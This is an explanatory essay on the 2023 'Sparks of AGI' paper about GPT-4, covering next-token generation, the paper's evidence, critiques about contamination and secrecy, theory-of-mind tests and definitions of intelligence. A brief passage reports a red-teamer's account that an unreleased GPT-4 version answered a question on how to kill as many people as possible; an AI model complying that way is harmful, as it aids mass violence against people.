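# The "Sparks of AGI" claim about GPT-4 and the argument that language models lack slow, deliberate reasoning

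## How GPT-4 produced an answer

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues at Microsoft Research published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence: Early experiments with GPT-4". GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest large language model, a program that takes in text and writes a continuation of it. Bubeck and his colleagues argued that it could reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with broad, roughly human-level ability. Researchers have never agreed on a definition of AGI. The paper also reported that GPT-4 could not plan ahead. Other writers described this weakness with a term from psychology, saying that language models lack "System 2", or slow, effortful thinking.

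Judging either statement requires knowing how GPT-4 turned a question into an answer. OpenAI kept many details secret, but it published the general design, and it had described the earlier model GPT-3 quite fully.

### Tokens and next-word prediction

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark, and each has a number in a fixed list. Cook (2025), in *The difference between tokens and words*, put the sentence "Hello world!" through the tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and got three numbers: 9906 for "Hello", 1917 for "world" and the space before it, and 0 for the exclamation mark. The tokenizer splits rarer words into fragments such as "pre" or "ized". OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of four characters per token, or about 75 words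 per 100 tokens.

The model's one basic operation is next-word prediction (strictly, next-token prediction). Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) describes how it learns to do this well. The network contains a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights, which start out random, so it produces gibberish at first. Engineers feed it a passage with the last word removed and compare its prediction with the actual word. An algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to make that word a little more probable and the others a little less. The process repeats with other passages. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because it already contains the right answers.

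The usual measure of error in this training is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. If that probability was 0.5, the loss is about 0.69, and if it was 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The loss is zero only if the probability was 1. Training lowers the average loss over an enormous body of text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text, most of it from a filtered crawl of the web, with books and Wikipedia added. Sanderson and Sun estimate that a person reading day and night would need more than 2,600 years to read that much.

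### One forward pass

To make a single prediction, the computer runs the input through the network once, which is called a forward pass. GPT-4 is a transformer, a type of network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers that all do the same two kinds of computation.

Each token first becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers (12,288 of them in the largest version of GPT-3). The vectors then pass through a series of layers (96 in GPT-3), each of which modifies them. In the attention step, information moves between positions in the text. In *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, the journalist Timothy Lee and the cognitive scientist Sean Trott use the fragment "John wants his bank to cash the" to show how attention can carry information about "John" into the vector for "his", and how the surrounding words can settle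 that "bank" means a financial institution and not the side of a river. The feed-forward step works on each position separately and adds information stored in the weights during training.

Researchers at Brown University, whose work Lee and Trott recount, watched an answer form in stages within a single pass through a network. They gave a 24-layer version of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, a prompt that asked for the capital of Poland, and read off its top prediction for the next token after every layer. For the first 15 layers the prediction was a seemingly random word. From the 16th layer to the 19th it was "Poland", and from the 20th on it was "Warsaw". The researchers traced the change to the 20th layer's feed-forward step, and when they disabled that step the model no longer predicted "Warsaw".

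The number of stages in each pass is fixed. Wolfram (2023), in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, stresses that nothing loops back within a pass. The numbers move forward through the layers, and each artificial neuron does its calculation once for each new token. GPT-3 uses all 175 billion of its weights for every token, whether that token is the obvious end of a cliché or the result of a hard multiplication. A longer text takes more arithmetic, since attention has more positions to connect, but a harder text of the same length does not. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into the list of probabilities for the next token, which completes the pass.

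### Writing one token at a time

A forward pass predicts one token, and an answer may need hundreds, so the system repeats the process. Wolfram's example is the unfinished sentence "The best thing about AI is its ability to". The network computes probabilities for the next token, and the program picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the longer text through the network again. If the first token picked is "learn", the rest might go as follows.

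| Pass | Text that goes in | Token that comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best thing about AI is its ability to | learn |
| 2 | The best thing about AI is its ability to learn | from |
| 3 | The best thing about AI is its ability to learn from | experience |
| 4 | The best thing about AI is its ability to learn from experience | . |

By the third pass "learn" and "from", which the model itself has produced, are part of the input, and the network processes them just as it processes the nine words it started with. This is autoregressive generation: writing one token at a time, each chosen in the light of all the text before it. In mathematical terms, the model breaks the probability of a whole text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ into a product,

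P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where the upright bar means "given". Each pass supplies one factor. The basic procedure includes no step in which the program drafts several complete sentences, compares them and keeps the best.

The program also doesn't always pick the most probable token. Wolfram reports that doing so tends to produce flat text that sometimes repeats itself word for word, so developers add randomness. A setting called temperature controls how often a lower-ranked token is chosen. For essays, a value of about 0.8 seems to work best, though Wolfram admits that there is no theory behind the number. Because of this randomness, the same question can produce a different answer each time.

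An unlucky early choice can also matter a great deal, because the simple procedure cannot delete a token. In an episode of Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), recorded in the month of GPT-4's release, Bubeck said that when the model made an arithmetic error, the error became part of its context and GPT-4 then made more mistakes to justify it. The same mechanism can help when the model writes down a correct intermediate result, because every later pass can use it. Bubeck also found that GPT-4 calculated somewhat more accurately when asked to print each step. Wolfram calls this rereading an "outer loop". The network does not loop within a pass, but the system as a whole does, adding a visible token each time.

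The model can reread only the text that fits in its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens. According to OpenAI's announcement page, *GPT-4*, the standard version of the model had 8,192, or roughly 6,000 English words, and some users got a version with 32,768, about 50 pages. The window has to hold both the user's question and the answer so far. A model without outside tools has no other working memory, because using it doesn't change its weights. GPT-4 could follow a new rule that a user explained within a conversation, but Bubeck said it started again from nothing in the next one.

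### From text predictor to chatbot

A model with only this training, known as a base model, continues documents, so its output is not always helpful. On the web, a question may be followed by an answer or by four more questions from the same exam paper, and a base model may continue either way. OpenAI said that the base version of GPT-4 needed carefully designed prompts even to respond to a question with an answer.

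The remedy was further training on human feedback using reinforcement learning, a method that gives each of a system's attempts a numerical reward and adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied its version to GPT-3. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good example answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked different answers the model gave to the same prompt, and the researchers used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, GPT-3 produced answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

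This modest addition had a large effect. The contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. But they were mostly judging whether an answer did what the user wanted. When OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after this stage on the multiple-choice parts of various exams, the two versions did equally well on average. The abilities at issue in the Sparks paper therefore came mainly from next-word prediction, and human feedback made them easier to use. The tuned model still writes the way the base model does, with one forward pass for each token.

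### The release of GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a web chatbot built on the GPT-3.5 models, on 30 November 2022. Less than two months later Microsoft, already OpenAI's main backer after investments in 2019 and 2021, announced a third. OpenAI (2023) described it as a "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment", and DW's *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI* (2023) reported that Microsoft did not disclose the sum. Microsoft also supplied the supercomputers that OpenAI used to train its models. In February 2023 it launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, that ran on an early version of GPT-4, though this was not yet public. By then some Microsoft researchers, including Bubeck's group, had been experimenting with the unreleased model for months.

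Everyone else first got access on 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT subscribers and opened a waiting list for software developers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published with the release, confirmed that the model was a transformer, trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data and then tuned with human feedback, as outlined above. OpenAI withheld the model's size, architectural details, hardware, computing power and method of assembling the training data, citing competition and safety. Figures such as 96 layers or 175 billion parameters belong to GPT-3, and outsiders could not say how far GPT-4 departed from them.

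Gary Marcus, a scientist and persistent critic of the field's claims, immediately objected in Communications of the ACM that this was a step backwards for science, because without such facts nobody could explain the model's successes or predict its failures. The objection has some force for the Sparks paper. Bubeck said in the podcast that even his team, which had access that outsiders lacked, did not know exactly what data GPT-4 had been trained on, so they could not rule out that it included the standard tests. They also worked for a company that had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. This doesn't make their observations wrong, but for a while very few people could check them.

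OpenAI published GPT-4's results on many exams, and they were uneven. GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10 per cent of candidates, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10 per cent. But its rating on Codeforces, a programming contest website, was below the 5th percentile, and it solved 3 of 45 hard problems from Leetcode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. OpenAI also warned that the model could be confidently wrong and did not take care to double-check its work where a mistake was likely. People who pass the bar exam can usually be trusted to check a sum, but GPT-4 could not. This contrast left open whether it was generally intelligent in any sense, and whether it lacked the ability to deliberate, that is, to spend extra steps on a problem, comparing options, checking results and revising them before it answered.

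## The claim in the "Sparks" paper and the evidence offered for it

### Two claims of different strength

Bubeck and his colleagues filled 154 pages, largely with examples of GPT-4 at work, and worded their main claim in more than one way. In the abstract, they placed GPT-4 in a new group of language models, along with ChatGPT and Google's PaLM, that "exhibit more general intelligence than previous AI models". This comparison could be true of a system that fell far short of any human, as long as it could do a wider range of things than its predecessors. A few lines later, they wrote that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI. Whether that classification is right depends on what counts as an AGI and how much an incomplete one may lack.

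The words "reasonably be viewed" mean only that the view is defensible. The authors did not always hedge like this. In a reply posted the next day, Marcus quoted another sentence, in which they said that GPT-4 "attains a form of general intelligence".

The "Sparks" paper also limits its claim, in a passage reproduced by the technology news site The Decoder. It does not claim that GPT-4 is perfect at what it does, that it comes close to doing anything a human can do, or that it has motives and goals of its own. It acknowledges that common definitions of AGI include the last two. The Decoder concluded that, with these excluded, the key message seemed to be that GPT-4 showed more general intelligence than older models. That understates the paper's claim a little. Few people who had used GPT-4 would have disputed that comparison, and the long argument that followed was about whether to class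 it as an early version of AGI.

The case for it goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is a very general mental capability. It includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. (This is a 1994 definition, which the authors later withdrew.)
2. GPT-4 came close to human performance on difficult tasks in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law, psychology and other fields, without special prompting.
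3. The tasks were new to GPT-4, so it was not just retrieving stored answers.
4. GPT-4 therefore had many of the listed abilities, and had them more fully than earlier models.
5. It lacked some of them, planning in particular.
6. It is therefore reasonable to view GPT-4 as an early and incomplete AGI.

The comparison with earlier models depends on no step after the fourth. To reach the sixth, a reader must also accept that a system without some of the listed abilities is an unfinished general intelligence rather than something else. Most critics, however, disputed the claim that the tasks were new.

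### Why the authors made up their own tests

Researchers usually assess AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Bubeck said in the Microsoft Research podcast that his team had largely given these up, partly because GPT-4 might have seen the questions during training, a problem known as contamination. Google had tried to guard against this in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, by planting a code in the files. A model that can produce the code has almost certainly been trained on the files, and GPT-4 could produce it. Bubeck also said that the standard tests were too easy for GPT-4. Much of what interested him had no answer key. If a test asks for a film review and the model's review is quite unlike the human example, it may be worse or better.

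He preferred to ask difficult, creative questions that nobody could look up, and then discuss the answers. He pointed out that search engines also answer hard questions, yet nobody calls them intelligent. GPT-4 impressed him because it could go back over an answer, explain it and discuss it.

The worry about contamination was well founded, but it also applies to improvised questions. A researcher who cannot see the training data can only guess how new a question is, and parts of an answer may be in the data even if the whole answer is not. An improvised test also has no fixed number of questions, so a reader can't tell how many attempts failed. GPT-4 failed most of the hard Leetcode problems, which is evidence against the objection that the tests were too easy.

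### A unicorn, a proof in verse and a job interview

Bubeck was convinced by a unicorn that GPT-4 drew at his request. He chose a unicorn because his three-year-old daughter loved them, and he asked for it in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in scientific documents. A TikZ picture is a list of text commands that put lines and shapes at given coordinates. The early version of GPT-4 that the team used worked only with text, so it had to place every part of the animal without seeing the result. The unicorn was imperfect but had its horn, tail and legs. Bubeck took this as a sign that GPT-4 had grasped the concept of a unicorn. Earlier image-recognition networks could label a photograph of a cat, but a tiny change to the picture could make them give a completely different label, which suggested to researchers that the networks had never grasped the concept of a cat.

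Bubeck was "pretty sure" that there was no TikZ unicorn online for GPT-4 to copy, since it made no sense to draw one in a mathematical language, and he said that further experiments had confirmed this. Sceptical readers answered that people have been drawing animals with this kind of code for years and that a simple search turns up plenty of examples. GPT-4 could have adapted a drawing of a horse. This weakens the claim of novelty but doesn't refute it, because a model that can put a horn on the horse's head, at the right size and angle, has done more than retrieve a drawing. How much more depends on which drawings were in the training data, which only OpenAI could check.

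The "Sparks" paper also asked GPT-4 to prove that there are infinitely many primes, with every line of the proof rhyming. The standard argument goes back to Euclid. If there were finitely many primes, you could multiply them all together and add 1. The result would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so its prime factors would have to be missing from the list, which contradicts the assumption that the list was complete. GPT-4 put this argument into verse. But the proof appears in many textbooks and web pages, and critics objected that the only new work was turning known material into rhyme, which is the sort of thing language models do best. I think the critics are right about the mathematics, because the poem is almost no evidence that GPT-4 could find a proof, though it is good evidence that the model could meet two unrelated demands at once.

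"Sparks of AGI" marked as correct a harder proof by GPT-4, about an unknown function g, that skipped a step. Given that g(x) + g(y) ≤ 2xy, GPT-4 considered the case where g(x) is greater than x². It asserted that g(y) must then be less than y², and named the contradiction that would otherwise follow without showing how. One reader called the line nonsense. Another reader supplied the missing argument. If g(y) were at least y², then g(x) + g(y) would be greater than x² + y², which is never less than 2xy because (x − y)² is never negative. The first reader then changed the verdict from "incorrect" to "incomplete". Markers often excuse a skipped step in a good student's proof because they assume the student could supply it, but nobody knew whether GPT-4 could.

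Bubeck said GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineering jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta, and scored better on the Amazon one than every human user of the website that hosted it. He called GPT-4 "absolutely superhuman at coding", which is hard to reconcile with its very low rating on Codeforces. But he also warned against concluding that Amazon could hire GPT-4. Interviewers make unstated assumptions about candidates. They don't check whether an applicant will remember today's work tomorrow, because people nearly always do, but GPT-4 did not.

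Critics of exam results in general also pointed to memorisation. A person who has memorised some of the answers has usually learned the subject along the way, but a language model can store far more text than any person, so its score is weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar problem. "Sparks" tried to avoid this problem by asking GPT-4 to write a new optimiser (the part of a training program that adjusts a network's weights). The paper said that the program appeared nowhere in the literature or on the internet, so GPT-4 could not have memorised it. Readers asked how this had been checked, which is hard to do because a search for matching text will miss the same program written slightly differently.

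### Invented tools

Bubeck's team also told GPT-4 that it could use tools by writing commands such as SEARCH("query") to look something up or CALC(expression) to do a calculation, and it used them when they were needed. This is rather weak evidence of intelligence, because once a prompt has offered a command, the command becomes a likely continuation of the text. A fairer test would leave the model to identify that it needed help.

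Bubeck put more weight on tools that he had made up. He would describe an invented API, a set of commands through which one program uses another, and GPT-4 would solve a problem with it. This guards well against memorisation, because nobody could have published instructions for an API that did not exist. But GPT-4 failed at an easy task when the authors gave it an API whose functions worked in reverse, including one for picking out a character and one for joining pieces of text. It called them as if they were the ordinary versions. So GPT-4 coped well with new names for familiar operations, but did much worse when an operation looked familiar and behaved differently.

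### Stories about what people believe

Psychologists found the same kind of failure in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. Bubeck said that he could not really distinguish GPT-4's theory of mind from an adult's, while a recent paper had put ChatGPT's at about the level of a seven-year-old. He was also impressed by a personal experience. He told GPT-4 about an argument in which he had not understood what his wife wanted from him, and felt that he learned something from its answer. The advice may well have been good, but GPT-4 may have drawn on the many discussions of marital arguments on the web.

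In the more exact standard test, a child hears about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, reads the label. The child must say what Sam believes is in the bag, which requires separating what Sam knows from what the child knows. Most children begin to manage this at about age four. In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 did as well on such stories as nine-year-olds, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models on its own.

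In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman took Kosinski's stories and changed small details that should change the answer. In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. Ullman recorded the probability that GPT-3.5 assigned to each way of completing a sentence about what the character believes.

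| Story | Detail changed | GPT-3.5's preferred answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popcorn bag | None | Chocolate (right) | 99% |
| Popcorn bag | The bag is transparent | Chocolate (wrong) | 95% |
| Popcorn bag | Sam cannot read | Chocolate (wrong) | 98% |
| Popcorn bag | A friend she believes has told her it holds popcorn | Chocolate (wrong) | 97% |
| Popcorn bag | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate (wrong) | 87% |
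| Moved cat | None | Basket (right) | 98% |
| Moved cat | The containers are transparent | The original container (wrong) | 94% |
| Moved cat | The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | Basket (wrong) | 97% |
| Moved cat | Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | Basket (wrong) | 97% |
| Moved cat | The question is about Mark, who moved it | Basket (wrong) | 99% |

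Even an accidental double space in the story could change GPT-3.5's answer. When Ullman asked about the transparent bag differently, by having the model complete a sentence about what Sam loves eating, it correctly answered popcorn. With the double space, it answered chocolate.

Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than an average score. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should credit it with 99 per cent mastery of multiplication, because a machine that had learned the general method would not fail there. He also thought that researchers should start from a strong presumption that machines lack theory of mind, since people tend to see minds where there are none.

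Ullman's result seriously weakened Kosinski's conclusion, but it did not settle anything about GPT-4, which Ullman had not tested. The best evidence on GPT-4 comes from *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, in which Pi, Vadaparty, Bergen and colleagues (2024) gave a June 2023 version of the model fourteen stories about transparent containers, twenty times each. It was right about 20 per cent of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have given 50 per cent, so the label was pulling GPT-4 towards the wrong answer.

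The researchers then added one hint at a time to find where the reasoning failed. Explaining that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. Adding that the character looked at the container raised the score to about 40 per cent, and adding that she also recognised what was inside raised it to about 90 per cent. A control sentence of the same length, in which she recognised what the label said, gave only 27 per cent, so the improvement did not come just from the extra words. Pi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns but was missing a piece of common sense, the step from looking at a thing to knowing what it is. Their last hint comes close to giving the answer away, but a model that had only learned to repeat the label should have kept repeating it.

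GPT-4 did very well on unaltered tests. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) compared language models with 1,907 people, and GPT-4 matched or beat the participants on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did poorly at spotting a faux pas, apparently because it avoided committing to a conclusion, not because it had failed to draw one. But the study relied partly on established tests, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cautions that tasks from earlier work were probably in GPT-4's training data. According to another review, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), GPT-4 was nearly perfect on questions about what one person thinks another person thinks, but its accuracy fell sharply on questions that added a third person to the chain.

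Later models closed much of this gap. Ullman had apologised in a footnote for probably spoiling his own test, because future models would train on his paper. To avoid this problem, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote fourteen new stories based on seven of his alterations. They gave them to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, all of which can write out lengthy reasoning before they answer. The models mostly got full marks on five of the alterations. Claude earned all ten points on these with its reasoning switched on, and seven with it off. In one story, Jake puts toys into a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box held shoes, but it reversed its answer when the researchers asked why.

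The models did much worse on the other two alterations. None scored any points when an object was on a container instead of in it, and only GPT-5 scored any when the containers were transparent, getting half marks. In one of these failures, the summary of Claude's reasoning described the story as a "classic false belief task", which looks very much like the pattern-matching that Ullman suspected. De Haan and colleagues proposed instead that people solve these stories by picturing the room, while a model has to work out in words what a person would see at a glance. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

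Other tests of GPT-5 were more favourable. In a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it assigned almost 100 per cent probability to the place where a character wrongly thought an object was, while GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, was erratic. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) set a more practical task, in which the model had to plan actions that would lead others to hold particular beliefs without persuading them verbally. GPT-5 completed about 80 per cent of the tasks, more than the human participants, but changes of context affected it more than them.

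Bubeck's comparison with an adult was therefore too generous to GPT-4, since very few adults would think that someone looking at a clear bag of popcorn believes it is full of chocolate. The opposite view, that the models had merely memorised some famous stories, can't easily explain why one added clause corrected most of GPT-4's errors, or why later models passed most of the newly written versions.

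### Hand-picked examples, secret data and an unreleased model

Some readers thought the authors had set out to make a case and had collected tasks that GPT-4 did well. The authors could answer that they reported limitations wherever they found them and devoted a section to failures of planning. They could also say that one success is enough for some purposes, since a single recognisable drawing of a unicorn shows that a text-only model can produce one. But "close to human-level" is a claim about how often a system succeeds, so readers need to know how many attempts there were and who chose them.

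Marcus objected, more basically, that the paper's central claim could not be tested because outside scientists had no access to the training data. He called the paper a press release "masquerading as science". He wrote that nobody would read on if an unknown crank announced a great discovery, refused to explain how it worked and offered only some output. Coca-Cola may keep its formula secret, but it doesn't ask for scientific credit. He also thought the claim too vague to be worth much, and asked whether a calculator or Siri might count as an early, incomplete AGI.

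The vagueness of "incomplete" and the secrecy about the training data are separate faults. Publishing the data could have shown whether GPT-4 had seen the questions before, but not what "incomplete" allows. Researchers can partly get around the secrecy by writing new questions, or by altering old ones so that the memorised answer is wrong, as Ullman did. This works only while the questions stay new. Marcus passed on a warning from the computer scientist Ernie Davis that OpenAI had begun to add users' experiments to its training data, in which case a good question might be usable only once.

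Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main reason for the company's secrecy and that safety, the other reason, would matter more as models grew more capable. The secrecy was understandable for a company, but it left a gap in the Sparks paper's argument that its authors could not fill. The Decoder asked how many of GPT-4's new abilities came from additional training data, which nobody outside OpenAI could find out. The same article remarked that the work was good publicity for GPT-4 either way. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was another reason to want someone else to repeat the observations.

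Repeating the paper's experiments was difficult because the team had used an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI was still developing and never released. In The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, Labenz, whom OpenAI had recruited to look for dangerous behaviour before the launch, described an early version as "totally amoral". He said it would do whatever a user asked, including answering a question about how to kill as many people as possible. OpenAI changed this before the public got access. Outsiders who tried the paper's prompts were therefore using a different model, so a different answer would not have shown that the paper was wrong. Even released models do not stay available for long. Pi and colleagues could not run their follow-up experiments on GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had withdrawn the version they had started with.

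### Who has to prove what

On 25 March 2025, Bubeck, who had by then moved to OpenAI, defended his view in a public debate with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Bender and her co-authors had coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for a system that strings words together by probability without regard to meaning. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) gives an account of the debate. They debated whether language models really understand or only mimic their training data. Much of their disagreement was about evidence, and it also applies to the separate question of whether the models are AGI.

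Bender argued that the claim that a language model understands is extraordinary, and that anyone who makes it must provide extraordinary evidence, including access to the data. She said that models train only on the form of words, while people who use language also draw on the situation and on each other, and that a chatbot seems to make sense because the reader is making sense of it. In her view, giving a system text and looking at the text it returns tests only how closely it models its training data, though it may look like a test of reasoning.

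Bubeck replied that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder". He did not think benchmarks could show it, although in a couple of years models had gone from school mathematics to problems that no human could solve alone. He thought the only way to judge was to interact with a system and probe how deep it could go. He suggested that people ask whether a chatbot had helped them understand something, rather than whether the chatbot itself understood. By the end he called the models both parrot and spark, and said the balance was shifting.

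Both positions have a weakness. Bubeck's test relies on the impressions of the person at the keyboard, and people attribute minds very readily, which is why Ullman wanted a sceptical starting point. A useful explanation also doesn't require understanding, since a textbook can provide one. Bender's demand for open data is reasonable and would help to settle many particular cases. But if text output can only show how well a system models its training data, no performance could count as evidence of understanding, however new the problem, and it is unclear what the extraordinary evidence would be. Ullman made a similar argument about future models that might pass every variation of his stories. He thought one could still deny them theory of mind while accepting the same tests for children, because people judge minds partly by what they know of the process behind the behaviour. That view is coherent,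 but it moves the question from what a model can do to how it does it, and the "Sparks" paper offered evidence only about what GPT-4 could do.

### What GPT-4 lacked, on Bubeck's own account

Bubeck acknowledged on the Microsoft Research podcast that GPT-4 still hallucinated, or made things up, a good deal. When his team asked where to find the McDonald's at Seattle's airport, it answered gate C2 instead of B3. He expected a milder form of the problem, in which a summary includes something that was not in the original text, to be solved soon, because a second copy of GPT-4 could compare the two and find the addition. He knew of no such remedy for errors about the outside world. GPT-4 had also produced no new mathematics, and it was unreliable at arithmetic and planning. "Sparks of AGI" listed several things to improve, including long-term memory, continual learning, the model's sense of when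 to be confident and its sensitivity to how a question is worded, and suggested that further progress might require something beyond next-word prediction.

To explain how GPT-4 could still count as general intelligence, Bubeck accepted a distinction that his interviewer, Ashley Llorens, suggested between lower-case AGI, meaning intelligence of a more general kind, and capitalised AGI, the field's long-standing goal. GPT-4 fit the lower-case version, he said, because it could follow any topic a user raised, reason about it, use tools and interact with people. In his view it was not capitalised AGI because it lacked memory and learning. Nothing carried over from one session to the next, so nobody could teach it a lasting new concept without retraining it.

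Bubeck thought that with those two additions it would deserve the capital letters. He knew that others would also require a body and experience of the physical world, but he thought a general intelligence could be purely digital. Its lack of any motivation of its own seemed to him more a philosophical question than a technical one. He also did not require an AGI to cope with every environment or always choose the best action, since humans do neither. He said that a small change in their surroundings can confuse people for a week, and that they may need months to adapt.

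This makes the claim about GPT-4 more modest than the paper's title suggests. It also reveals a tension in the argument, because the paper's starting definition of intelligence included learning from experience, which GPT-4 lacked. The definition also included planning. Bubeck left planning out of his two conditions for the capital letters, although earlier in the same interview he had called GPT-4's inability to plan ahead a very serious limitation.

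## What "general intelligence" has to mean for the claim to be true

Bubeck and his colleagues took their definition of intelligence, which GPT-4 only partly met, from a statement printed in The Wall Street Journal on 13 December 1994. Linda Gottfredson, an educational psychologist, wrote the statement, and 52 researchers signed it. The definition lists seven abilities, from reasoning and planning to learning from experience.

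The definition describes people, who nearly always have all seven abilities to some degree, so it includes no rule for a system that has only some of them. GPT-4 arguably had four: reasoning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and comprehending complex ideas. It learned quickly within a conversation but kept nothing afterwards, and it could not plan. It therefore had general intelligence if more than half of the abilities are enough, but not if all seven are required. Bubeck chose the more generous reading in a talk at MIT that the writer Cal Newport has described. He suggested that people should call GPT-4 intelligent if they care about solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas and reasoning about new things, a list that left out planning and learning from experience.

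### Why the authors withdrew the definition

Gottfredson wrote the statement to defend *The Bell Curve*, a book published that year by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray. They argued, among other things, that differences in average intelligence between racial groups are partly genetic, a view mainstream scientists now consider discredited. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, wrote to Bubeck to tell him where his definition came from. He and his co-authors removed both the citation and the definition. In *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, an extract from their 2025 book, Bender and Hanna credit him with acting quickly.

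The objection to the source is fair as a criticism of the scholarship. Researchers who announce the first signs of general intelligence in a machine ought to know the literature on intelligence, and a newspaper statement written for one side of a political dispute is a poor substitute. But the sentence they borrowed mentions neither race nor heredity, and a reader can reject the rest of Gottfredson's statement and still think that reasoning, planning and learning belong to intelligence. Withdrawing the definition therefore did not refute the claim about GPT-4, though it left the claim without a proper standard. Bender and Hanna complain that the revised paper has only a preliminary definition, with no references to psychology or cognitive neuroscience, and that complaint would hold even if the old source had been unobjectionable.

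They also make the much stronger claim that nobody can measure general intelligence and that trying to do so is inherently racist and ableist. If they are right, a better citation would not have fixed the problem.

The evidence on people, reviewed in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), supports them only in part. Since 1904 psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A single statistical factor, known as g, typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores. Separately constructed sets of tests yield almost the same g, with correlations above 0.95, and g predicts how people do in education and at work. So psychologists are measuring something, but they disagree about what. It may be a single capacity of the brain, or it may appear because every test draws on an overlapping sample of many small abilities,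 an explanation that dates from 1916. The moral objection to how people have used IQ tests would stand even if the tests were perfectly accurate.

Krakauer then treated language models as the test-takers. He collected results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Of these, 19 had scores on all five core tests, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. After he standardised the scores, a single factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variance across the five tests. On a scale from 0 for the weakest of the 19 models to 100 for the strongest, GPT-4 scored 58.

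That is a stronger general factor than anyone finds in people, though much of it may be an artefact. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, which is enough to produce correlations between test scores. The models also share much of their training data, and companies tune them to well-known tests. The factor has also weakened. On four of the tests, it explained 92 per cent of the variation among models from the year after GPT-4's release, but 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 on, although the later figure rests on only four models. A general factor describes how the members of a group differ from each other, so it can rank GPT-4 against other models but can't show where on the scale AGI begins.

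### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", after allowing for the knowledge built into the system, the amount of experience it has had, and how far the tasks differ from what it has practised. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither could have known in advance, the one that ends up with greater skill is more intelligent. Chollet wanted this measure to replace counting skills, because skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. A developer with unlimited training data can produce a system that is very good at any number of tasks and hopeless at the next one.

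By this standard, most of the evidence in the "Sparks" paper, such as mock job interviews and difficult questions, shows skill rather than intelligence. Judging intelligence from skill requires knowing how much experience produced it, and OpenAI has kept GPT-4's training data secret. GPT-3 had already needed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so GPT-4 was very probably an inefficient learner in training. It did better within a conversation, where it could use a made-up tool after reading a short description. But when the tool's functions worked in reverse, GPT-4 went back to their usual meanings, failing to make the kind of adjustment that counts toward intelligence under Chollet's definition.

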